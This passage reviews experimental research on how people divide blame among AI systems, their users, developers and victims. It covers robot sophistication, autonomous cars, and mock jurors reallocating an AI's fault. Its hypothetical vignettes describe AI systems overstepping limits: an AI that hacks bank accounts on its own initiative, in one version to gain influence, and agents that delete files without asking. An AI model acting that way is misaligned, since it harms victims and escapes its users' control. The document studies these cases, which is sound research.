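- The semi-sophisticated Jarvis has the missing concepts, can converse, and has a theory of mind, which means that it forms and tests hypotheses about what people think and feel.
- The sophisticated Jarvis has all of these abilities and something like emotions. For example, it learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

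Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk. Kneer and Stuart treated this as a measure of recklessness, which in law means knowingly taking a substantial risk of causing harm. The robot's sophistication explained about 35% of the variation in these ratings and 13% of the variation in blame. Participants blamed the unsophisticated robot much less than the other two, but did not blame the sophisticated robot significantly more than the semi-sophisticated one. They rated the action about equally wrong whichever robot did it.

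These results partly support the argument. People blamed the robot more once it could understand the danger, and giving it something like emotions made no further difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. But the semi-sophisticated robot also gained language and the concepts of pollution and health, any of which could have increased the blame. All three robots did the same job, so the experiment does not show that people blame a robot more for being better at farming.

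Participants also judged the farming company that used Jarvis to be more reckless, and its action more wrong, when the robot was unsophisticated. They tended to blame the company more as well, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers' conclusion that sophistication shifts blame from the company to the robot is therefore less well supported than their finding that it increases blame of the robot. A company that puts a crude robot in charge of hazardous chemicals may also deserve more blame for its own decision, even if no blame shifted from the robot.

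### Robots and ordinary machines

Reports of machinery accidents seldom describe what the machine knew. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether people would blame a robot without that information. They wrote 24 short accident reports in which either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" injures someone, changing only the label between versions. In one, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that the machine is moving goes through their shoulder.

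In the first study, 145 people each read eight reports, four with a robot and four with a machine. They rated the robots about 0.3 points higher on seven-point scales for both agency and blame. A second study with 143 people produced almost the same results and also measured perceived experience. Participants thought that both robots and machines felt almost nothing, so perceived experience could not explain why they blamed the robots more.

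Differences in perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame. This does not prove that perceiving agency caused the blame, because participants might have blamed the robot first and then credited it with more control, as Alicke's theory of blame validation would predict. Dawtry and Callan considered this unlikely and did not test it. The blame score also included agreement that the robot had caused the accident, although causing an accident is not the same as being at fault for it.

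Their third study is stronger on both counts. The researchers gave 282 people a description of an armed military robot with either more or less sophisticated abilities, and participants rated its agency before reading about any harm. They then read that the robot had fired its machine gun during a raid, in circumstances that were "not fully clear", and that a civilian girl had died. This time the blame score left out causation. Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more (3.53 against 2.95), but its sophistication did not significantly affect how much they blamed the commanding officer or the robot's operator. They blamed both humans far more than either robot.

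The more sophisticated robot had better sensors and was better at recognizing people and objects, which is close to skill in the argument's sense. But the robots also differed in how closely a human oversaw them, and autonomy can affect blame by itself.

Calling a device AI can have a similar effect to calling it a robot. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared an AI-powered car warning system with a purely mechanical one. Participants saw both as mere tools, but judged that only the AI-powered one shared responsibility with the driver.

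### Giving the AI a personality

An AI can also be made to seem more human without getting any better at its job. The first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) measured how much of a mind people saw in AI systems that had done something wrong. The 180 participants each read three scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

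The AI received 8% on average, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. For each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants gave the AI about four percentage points more. Perceived feeling was a stronger predictor than perceived agency, unlike in Dawtry and Callan's second study. One reason for the difference may be that almost nobody in that study thought the industrial machines could feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which compares many kinds of AI, also reports that perceived experience is relatively important to moral judgments about AI.

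In the second study, Joo varied how much of a mind people saw in the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes hiking, coffee and *Star Wars* and has a dog. The others read about an AI with no such details. The AI either gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale.

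The third study used a different AI, which showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The study described the AI to some of its 101 participants as Tony, a guitar player who has "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility, this time among parties that included the team that managed the AI.

| Who received blame | Study 2, no personality | Study 2, personality | Study 3, no personality | Study 3, personality |
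|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not asked | not asked | 31.0% | 30.1% |

In both studies, the AI received more blame when it had a personality. The company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total, so that blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less. When participants could rate everyone freely, they blamed the company slightly more, though not significantly. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but these results are weak evidence for that.

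In the third study, Joo also used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only differences in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, neither the increase in blame for the AI nor the decrease for the company would have been significant. A one-sided test is particularly hard to justify for the company, since Joo had not predicted which of the humans or organizations would be blamed less.

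The second study is better evidence that perceiving a mind increases blame. It is not evidence about skill, because personal details such as Tay's dog have no bearing on his ability to distribute vaccines. The personality made participants see slightly more agency in Tay as well as more feeling, so Joo's experiments cannot show which of the two increased blame.

Evidence about the effect of a human-like manner alone is mixed. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that Longin and colleagues found no difference between a car assistant that warned the driver in words and one that vibrated the steering wheel. But Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with AI Literacy* summarizes research in *Science Robotics* suggesting that when a robot gestures, nods and makes eye contact, people may treat its mistakes more as social offenses than as technical failures. *Anthropomorphism-based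 causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task.

### When ability works as an excuse

In most of these experiments, the AI is obviously involved in causing the harm. Kawai and colleagues studied what happens when its involvement is unclear. They had 48 people in Japan play a game for money against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more money or to give it to their partner. If one asked and the other gave, the asker received 100 yen and the giver 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave, neither received anything.

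The researchers falsely told participants that previous players had earned an average of 500 yen over the ten rounds. Every participant earned less than that. The partner's choices were random. Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the disappointing result and were responsible for it.

The more agency participants saw in the robot, the less they thought it had caused the result compared with themselves (a correlation of −0.40), and the less responsible they held it by the same comparison (−0.43). Agency here covered abilities such as memory, thought and planning, which would help a player do well. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants found it hard to believe that such an intelligent robot had gone wrong, so they looked for the fault in their own choices. Participants who saw more feeling in the robot held it more responsible compared with themselves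 (0.34).

The study was small, and none of these correlations appeared when the partner was a computer. It still points to a gap in the argument that people blame a system more when it seems more capable. In the Path Model, people ask who caused a harm before they ask who could have prevented it, and seeming competent can make people less likely to see a system as the cause. A user who thinks highly of a chatbot might likewise assume that a poor answer came from a badly worded question.

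Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that seeing a more impressive mind in a machine can also reduce the blame it gets for an accident it clearly caused. Some people may also blame an AI without seeing much of a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between how much fault mock jurors gave an AI and how much agency or feeling they saw in the AI they used every day (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero). However, these jurors rated the minds of everyday AI, while Joo asked about the system that had done the harm.

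### Higher expectations

Capability can also affect blame by raising the standard that people expect. Falling short of that standard is known as expectation violation. A spelling mistake looks worse in a professional editor's work than in a child's, and it may also look worse if it comes from a system that people expected to be nearly perfect.

*How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) tested this idea alongside perceived control. In the first of two experiments, 541 Americans read either about a patient who died after a brain operation or about losing a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI Robot". Participants rated how fair the events were, which is related to blame but not the same. The average rating was 2.28 out of 5 for the AI and 2.72 for the humans.

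Jones-Jang and Park found two opposing effects. Participants rated the AI's fairness more harshly because of how consistently they thought it had performed, which the researchers attribute to disappointed expectations. But participants also thought the AI had less control over the result than a human would, which made them more lenient. The second effect fits the argument that blame depends on the capacity to prevent harm.

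The evidence for disappointed expectations is indirect. Participants rated the AI's consistency only after reading about the failure, so the experiment did not measure their expectations beforehand. Everyone in the experiment also read about a bad result. Some may have thought it unfair to let a robot perform brain surgery or decide a lawsuit, regardless of the result.

Some evidence goes against the idea that people blame AI more because they expect more of it. Participants in a study by Franklin and colleagues said they had thought a mistake was more likely from the automated car than from the human driver. They still blamed the car more, so expecting it to drive better cannot be the reason. However, they were asked about this after several stories about crashes, which could have lowered their opinion of automated cars. In *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 people, human errors provoked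 stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. If people always expected more of AI, its errors should have upset them more.

### What happens when only the stated skill changes

The clearest test of whether perceived capability affects blame would give everyone the same story about an error and change only how capable the system is said to be. Jones-Jang and Park cite two older studies that come close, although the finding concerns disappointment rather than blame. People who had heard that a robot had limited abilities were less disappointed with it afterward than people who had heard that it was highly capable.

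Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary an AI's stated accuracy or model strength and then measure blame. *AI in the Workplace* (Hudspeth, 2025) varied whether managers saw an AI as reliable and whether the employee using it succeeded or failed. Managers expected better performance from employees who used the more reliable AI. A capable system can therefore raise the standard for its user, but the experiment was about evaluating employees, not blaming the AI.

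*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) illustrates how difficult it is to isolate the effect of an AI's skill. Liu and Li randomly assigned 300 adults to one of three scenarios about a legal decision made with AI. The scenarios differed in what the AI could do, how much authority the human had, and how easily that person could intervene, so any of these could explain a difference in perceived responsibility.

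A direct test might tell some participants that the office agent had handled 99% of earlier files correctly, and others that it had handled 80%. The better record would raise expectations and might make the loss seem more preventable, both of which should increase blame. But it could also make the deletion look like bad luck, or lead people to suspect that someone had given the agent poor instructions.

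## Dividing blame between the AI, its user and its developer

When the office agent deletes the client records, at least three parties might be at fault: the agent, the employee who asked it to free up space, and the company that developed it. How people judge them depends partly on the agent's autonomy. An agent that decides for itself which files the firm can do without has more autonomy than one that deletes the exact folder an employee named.

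In most experiments on this question, participants score each party separately, so the scores can add up to more than 100.

### A request for money

Carro and Lagnado studied autonomy in five experiments about the same fictional crime. Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a powerful general-purpose AI, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs its options and hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

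Participants scored Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 for cause, blame and foresight. They also answered a counterfactual question about how likely the losses would have been without each party. A low answer means the party made a large difference.

The first experiment, with 50 people, used only this version of the story. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They rated the likelihood of the losses at 16 out of 100 without the AI and 38 without Brown.

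Participants may have blamed the AI more because it was closest to the losses, broke the law and seemed to act on purpose. Of their written explanations for their scores, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy, 18% rule-breaking and only 6% capability. The story did not vary what the AI could do, so participants had little reason to mention capability.

### Who chose to hack the bank

In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the low-autonomy version, Brown sets both the goal and the means by telling the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. In the medium-autonomy version, he asks only for money and the AI chooses the means, as before. In the high-autonomy version, he asks for nothing. He tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence on society,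 so it hacks the bank.

| What Brown chose | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Foresight: AI | Foresight: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 | 52 | 81 |
| Goal only | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 | 69 | 42 |
| Neither | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 | 69 | 41 |

The AI's blame rose by 27 points when it chose the means, although it did the same thing to the bank. This is good evidence that autonomy increases the blame an AI receives. The 37-point drop in Brown's blame is harder to attribute to the AI's autonomy, because Brown was no longer ordering a crime and only the low-autonomy version calls him "a malicious user".

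Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no difference. The most likely reason is that the goal, getting money, was harmless. Participants probably cared about who had decided to hack a bank to get it, which was the AI in both versions. They might have blamed the AI more if it had chosen a harmful goal, such as ruining the bank, but no version tested this. The experiment also had just over 50 people per version, so it could have missed a real difference of around ten points.

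Two of the scores are surprising. Brown received 49 points of blame for merely talking about his plans, perhaps because participants suspected him of hinting or chose the middle of the scale when unsure. The AI received 47 even when it did exactly as Brown ordered, so participants did not see it as a blameless tool.

### When the AI gives the orders

The third experiment swapped the roles. In one version, a rogue AI tells Brown to make money by infiltrating the bank, and he does the hacking himself. In the other, the AI tells him only to "generate money quickly", and he decides to hack the bank. The table compares the blame scores with those from the second experiment.

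| Role in the crime | Blame if a human | Blame if an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack in response | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. When Brown chose to hack the bank, they gave him about 94 points of blame and the AI that had asked for money about 26. When the AI chose to hack the bank, the gap was much smaller.

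Participants blamed the AI 27 points less when it obeyed an order than when it chose the crime itself, but they blamed the human only 7 points less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because a person is free to refuse, so someone who carries out a criminal order seems to share the intention behind it, whereas an AI may seem compelled to obey. Participants had to make their own assumptions about whether the AI could have refused, because the stories left this out.

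The two columns partly compare people recruited for different experiments, whose average ages were 38 and 45, so random assignment does not rule out differences between the groups. Such differences alone probably don't explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

### Adding a careless developer

The fourth experiment added a developer who had also done something wrong. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not done adequate security tests, which experts said could have revealed the risk of this failure. Brown had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

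| Who received blame | Brown orders hack, no developer | Brown orders hack, with developer | AI chooses hack, no developer | AI chooses hack, with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 87 | 88 | 50 | 36 |
| AI | 47 | 49 | 74 | 68 |
| Developer | – | 78 | – | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the developer even more than the AI.

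In that version, Brown's blame was 14 points lower than when the story had no developer, even though he was now also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human affects only how people judge the other humans involved. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop in Brown's blame was barely significant (p = 0.044) and a direct test did not show that it was larger than the AI's. When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer did not reduce his blame.

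The counterfactual scores show that people may blame someone heavily without thinking that person made much difference. When Brown ordered the hack and the story included the developer, participants gave Brown 88 points of blame, even though they thought the losses would still have been fairly likely without him (59 out of 100, compared with 24 when there was no developer). Perhaps they assumed someone else would eventually misuse a system that could attack banks.

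Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a system does. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to this idea. The results show that people readily blame humans, but not that those humans deserve it. Nguyen and colleagues, who study how mock jurors reassign fault when an AI cannot bear it, cite research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

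### Splitting the AI into two parts

Many AI agents combine a language model, which interprets a request and plans what to do, with tools that carry out the plan. In the fifth experiment, the language model plans the hack and directs an "agentic tool", which takes users' login details and transfers the money.

When Brown ordered the hack, he received 93 points of blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50. When the AI chose to hack, the scores were 28, 70 and 79. In this second version, the tool received slightly but significantly more blame than the language model (p = 0.039), which is odd because the language model did the planning. Carro and Lagnado suggest that when two parties are of the same kind, people focus on the one closest to the harm. They cite an earlier experiment that found this pattern when both parties were human.

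When the AI chose to hack, participants blamed Brown 22 points less than in the second experiment, which described the AI as a single system. They scored everyone separately, so they didn't have to blame him less to blame someone else more. Naming a second culprit may have made his part seem smaller, or the fuller explanation of how the AI worked may have drawn attention away from him.

Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two parts reduced its score for causing the losses from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the language model's score alone. The two parts average 73.5, so the reduction was smaller than they state.

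### Whose intention counts

In the experiments with only Brown and the AI, participants gave most of the blame to whoever freely chose to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado call this kind of choice the intention of the action, which means acting knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. They distinguish it from the intention of the outcome, which means wanting or predicting the result. Being closest to the harm mattered less than choosing freely. The AI carried out the hack in every version of the second experiment, but participants blamed it more than Brown only when it had also chosen to do so. When both took part in a deliberate crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or followed it.

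The emphasis on free choice fits Alicke's model, in which blame depends partly on whether someone acted freely. But intention cannot explain all the results, since the developer received about 80 points of blame without intending anyone to lose money. The Path Model's branch for unintended harm covers this case.

The researchers inferred the importance of intention from how blame changed between stories, without asking participants to rate how intentional or autonomous each party's behavior was. The stories also make the AI's choice unusually clear by stating that it "took the initiative". After a real error, such as the loss of the client records, observers would have to work out what the AI had decided, and often nobody would have chosen to do anything wrong.

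All five experiments concerned the same bank hack and recruited their participants online from English speakers in Britain and the United States. Most versions of the story had between 50 and 85 readers. It is unclear whether the same pattern would hold for other harms or in other countries, or whether people would act on the judgments they stated.

### Cars with two drivers

Research on car crashes, where the errors are usually unintentional, has found a different pattern. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a standby driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. The standby driver monitors the main driver and can take over, so a human in that role is an overseer. A pedestrian dies in every story.

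When only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would have missed, participants blamed that driver about 60 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the driver who had kept to a safe course. It made no reliable difference whether the standby driver was a human or a machine.

In other stories, both drivers make a mistake. The main driver heads toward the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to intervene. In the first two studies, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine, whichever was the main driver.

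This was partly because sharing control with a human reduced the machine's blame. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 76. The machine's score fell to about 60 when a human standby driver also failed to act, and to about 49 when the human was driving and the machine was the standby driver. These scores combine ratings of blame and causation for both the car and the company that designed it, so they do not show how people divide blame between a car and its developer.

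The difference in blame between humans and machines was smaller in later studies. It was 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That last difference was still statistically significant, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups examined blamed the human more on average. There is therefore good evidence that people blame humans more, but the effect is probably smaller among the general public than the early studies found.

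Perceived capability does not seem to explain the difference. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the research, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that participants considered the human and the machine equally competent. The published paper does not settle on a reason for the difference, but notes that people tend to prefer explanations involving a voluntary human act to those involving a physical cause.

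In the version of the bank story in which Brown goes shopping, as in the car cases, an AI does something harmful and the human who should be watching fails to stop it. Yet participants gave Brown only 36 points of blame and the AI 68, whereas the standby driver got more blame than the automated car. This may be partly because the AI deliberately committed a crime, while the car only failed to swerve. The standby driver's duty was also clearer, because monitoring the car was their whole job, while Brown was an ordinary user whose duty to supervise the AI came from its developer.

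### Cars with one driver

Franklin and colleagues found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers, which seems to contradict Awad's results. They found this in both experiments, although in the larger one the difference was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

However, the two teams made different comparisons. Awad's participants read about a human and a machine sharing control of one car and scored both, while Franklin's read about a human or a machine driving alone and scored only that driver. People may judge a machine harshly when it is the only driver but blame it less when a human has also failed. Awad's finding that a fully automated car received more blame than a machine sharing control supports this explanation.

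Scoring only the driver may also have inflated the automated car's blame, because participants who were angry at its manufacturer could express that anger only by blaming the car. Franklin and colleagues doubt that shared responsibility explains their results, because a machine that shares responsibility with its developers and manufacturers should receive less blame than a human. But this assumes that participants would reserve some blame for people they weren't asked to judge.

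Another possible explanation is that people hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them slightly more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that missing information also affects how much people blame an AI compared with a human. In the study, 2,647 people investigated a crash in which either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car hits another car and injures its driver. After reading a deliberately vague description, participants gave the self-driving car 64 points of blame and the taxi driver 60. Once they had learned five more facts, including whether the driver had meant to crash and had tried to prevent it, their final scores for the human and the car did not differ significantly.

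People may therefore assume the worst about an automated car when they do not know what happened. This may not fully explain Franklin's results, because those stories described specific mistakes. Even in the vague version, the difference was only 4 points.

One of the five facts concerned driving skill, and participants blamed poor drivers about 5 points more than good ones. This contradicts the simple argument that greater capability brings more blame. The researchers suspect that participants thought about driving ability in general rather than whether the driver could have prevented this crash. Participants may also have thought that a bad driver should not have been on the road.

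Participants also scored other people and organizations connected with the crash.

| Who received blame | Human taxi driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 35 | 68 |
| Driving instructor | 21 | – |
| Manufacturer | – | 66 |
| Programmer | – | 71 |
| Injured driver of the other car | 21 | 26 |

Participants heavily blamed the people and companies behind the self-driving car, but they also blamed the car. They gave the programmer more than three times as much blame as the taxi driver's instructor. This agrees with the high blame for the developer in the bank story, even though the car's developer had not done anything obviously wrong. The slightly higher blame for the injured driver is more troubling. The researchers suggest that people look beyond the vehicle for someone to blame, perhaps because they believe automated cars drive better than humans.

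### Warnings from a tool

People can hold an AI partly responsible even if it never controls the car. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that has the right of way. The driver has an AI assistant that can give warnings. The assistant is on in some versions and off in others, and the driver either crashes or avoids the other car. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

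Participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible for a crash when it was switched on than when it was off, and the driver 28 points less responsible. Blame ratings followed the same pattern. Participants still considered the driver much more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. They gave the assistant some responsibility even though they saw it as a tool.

In a follow-up with 194 people, participants assigned the mechanical warning system no more responsibility for a crash when it was on than when it was off. They assigned the driver 17 points less responsibility when it was on. This difference was not significant in the main analysis, although its reported confidence interval excludes zero. The evidence that people assign responsibility to the AI system but not to the mechanical one is therefore stronger than the evidence that only an AI system reduces the driver's responsibility.

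The AI assistant also earned more credit than blame. Its responsibility was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the crash happened, while the driver's responsibility hardly changed. We would expect the opposite if people judged machines especially harshly for bad outcomes. Longin and colleagues point to a similar pattern among human advisers, who tend to receive more credit for good results than blame for bad ones.

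But this asymmetry need not be a bias. Longin and colleagues describe the result as depending on what the driver "manages or fails to do". If the assistant gave the same useful warning in both versions, it helped the driver who avoided the crash and did nothing wrong when the other driver crashed. A better test of bias would include an assistant that gives a false warning or none at all, so that people could blame the AI for an error.

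## Where blame goes when an AI cannot bear it

Participants in most of these experiments could blame an AI system as much as they liked. Outside the laboratory, the firm that lost seven years of client records cannot sue the office agent that deleted them. Any compensation must come from a person or a company, so the payout may depend on who is assigned the AI's share of the blame.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

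*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for it because the manual describes what the machine will do. The person who lights a candle is at fault if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own video images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer chose a sound learning method but could not know what the rover would learn on Mars. This is a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it.

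However, control over one particular action is a demanding test. In another example, a learning elevator strands an executive, and Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling it without a proper warning. Developers can often prevent a type of harm without predicting the exact error, such as by making an agent ask before it deletes anything. In the Path Model, that ability to prevent harm would be enough to make them candidates for blame.

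In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries instead that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came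 back.

The French investigators listed the sensors, the warnings and the crew's training among the causes, along with the pilots' actions. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish writes that they should have had the knowledge and time to correct it, so they deserved some blame, but less than they received. Elish infers what the public thought from news coverage and official reports, without measuring how much readers blamed anyone. Operators do not always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians' screens showed that it had delivered no dose, and the press blamed the computer.

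In a responsibility gap, it would be unfair to blame anyone, whereas in a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person or blame someone too much. A gap can lead to a crumple zone. For example, if nobody had real control over the office agent's mistake, the firm might still fire the employee who typed the request.

### Asking jurors to divide fault twice

Nguyen and colleagues designed an experiment to find out where an AI's share of blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors and trained them to recognize legally relevant fault. Conduct counted as fault only if it was careless, the harm probably would not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

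Each juror judged two of four cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her. The fan made one of the recordings with an AI system, but nobody knows whether the scammer used that one.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor. He follows its diet plan and also fasts, on a friend's advice. The fasting damages his kidneys.
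- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trains the system on it, strangers extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes files from a server he shares with a neighbor, who had ignored advice to label and back up his data.

In the experiment, jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer (here, the company that had both developed and released the AI) and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, jurors learned how the law uses fault to determine payments and divided the fault once more. They could see their earlier answers throughout, so any changes were probably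 deliberate.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Across all 190 jurors, the AI was blamed in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. In the kidnapping and diet cases, nothing showed that the company's product had caused the harm.

Jurors disagreed about how separate the AI was from its maker. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had not checked "with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company as well. Another gave the AI 35% but wrote that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The form listed the AI as one of four parties, which may have encouraged some jurors to blame it.

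### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that shifts from an AI to the user or the victim instead of to the deployer. They measured it against two benchmarks for where the blame should have gone.

Let V, D, U and A be the percentages of fault that a juror first gives the victim, deployer, user and AI. Let V′, D′ and U′ be the percentages after the AI is ruled out. The absolute benchmark gives all of the AI's fault to the deployer and leaves the other shares alone. Anything the victim and user gain is leakage:

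Absolute leakage = (V′ − V) + (U′ − U)

The proportional benchmark removes the AI and scales up the other three shares until they total 100, keeping the ratios between them the same. Leakage is whatever the victim and user receive beyond that:

Proportional leakage = [V′ − 100V/(100 − A)] + [U′ − 100U/(100 − A)]

One juror's verdict on the leaked manuscript shows the difference.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
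|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first verdict | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute benchmark | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror's second verdict | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Absolute leakage is (25 − 10) + (45 − 35), or 25 points. Proportional leakage is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points. Both exceed the AI's original 15 points because the juror also took 10 points of fault from the company.

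Two other jurors began with the same verdict on this case. One moved all 15 points to the company, so no blame leaked by either measure. The other ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. That is 8 points of absolute leakage but no proportional leakage beyond rounding.

The researchers counted a verdict as leaking if the victim's or user's share of blame exceeded the benchmark by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

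| Benchmark | Leaked to user only | To victim only | To both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 31 | 23 | 17 | 71 of 97 (73%) |
| Proportional | 13 | 10 | 3 | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The second total leaves out two verdicts that assigned all of the fault to the AI, because they had no other shares to scale up.

### Which benchmark is fair

Blame leakage is either the usual result or happens about a quarter of the time, depending on the benchmark. The choice of benchmark is partly moral, because counting every point of blame not assigned to the deployer as a leak assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI does. Nguyen and colleagues use this assumption as a reference point without committing to it.

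There are legal arguments for holding companies responsible. If an AI system is like an employee, the employer takes on all of its share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. If an AI system is more like a product, its maker may be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. The European Union applies such a rule to AI products released from December 9, 2026, but no American state has adopted one specifically for AI. A company can also insure itself against accidents and spread the cost over its customers, which a victim usually can't do.

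But putting all the blame on the deployer can also be unfair. In the data loss case, the user gave the AI the password to a shared server and never mentioned that his neighbor's files were on it. A juror who learns that the AI cannot be at fault may reasonably hold the user partly responsible for the deletion because of that omission.

The proportional benchmark follows what American courts usually do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In a California case, two defendants responsible for 10% and 40% of the harm had to cover an insolvent party's 50%, so their shares rose to 20% and 80%. This method has its own weakness when jurors blame the AI in place of its maker. The juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data gave the company none. If that juror had later divided all 65 points between the two neighbors in proportion to their existing shares, the proportional measure would have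 shown no leakage, even though the company would have received none of the blame.

Neither measure shows how much of the change came from ruling out the AI. No group of jurors repeated the task with the AI still on the form, so some may have changed their minds on a second reading. Real jurors would also never see the four-party form. The experiment suggests where blame for an AI might go in a trial, but it cannot show that real verdicts include that blame.

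### What predicted the verdicts

Before dividing the fault, jurors answered the Path Model's yes-or-no questions about cause, intention, obligation and capacity for each party. The model predicted well which of two parties would receive more fault, but it was poor at predicting when two parties would receive similar amounts. When a juror gave identical answers about two parties, those parties' shares of fault were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the juror's three shares had been shuffled at random. The researchers' original test required both kinds of prediction to hold, and only about 45% of verdicts passed it.

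This is not surprising, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how hard it would have been to prevent the loss. Two people can both have been able to prevent it, even if one only had to tick a box and the other had to rebuild a product.

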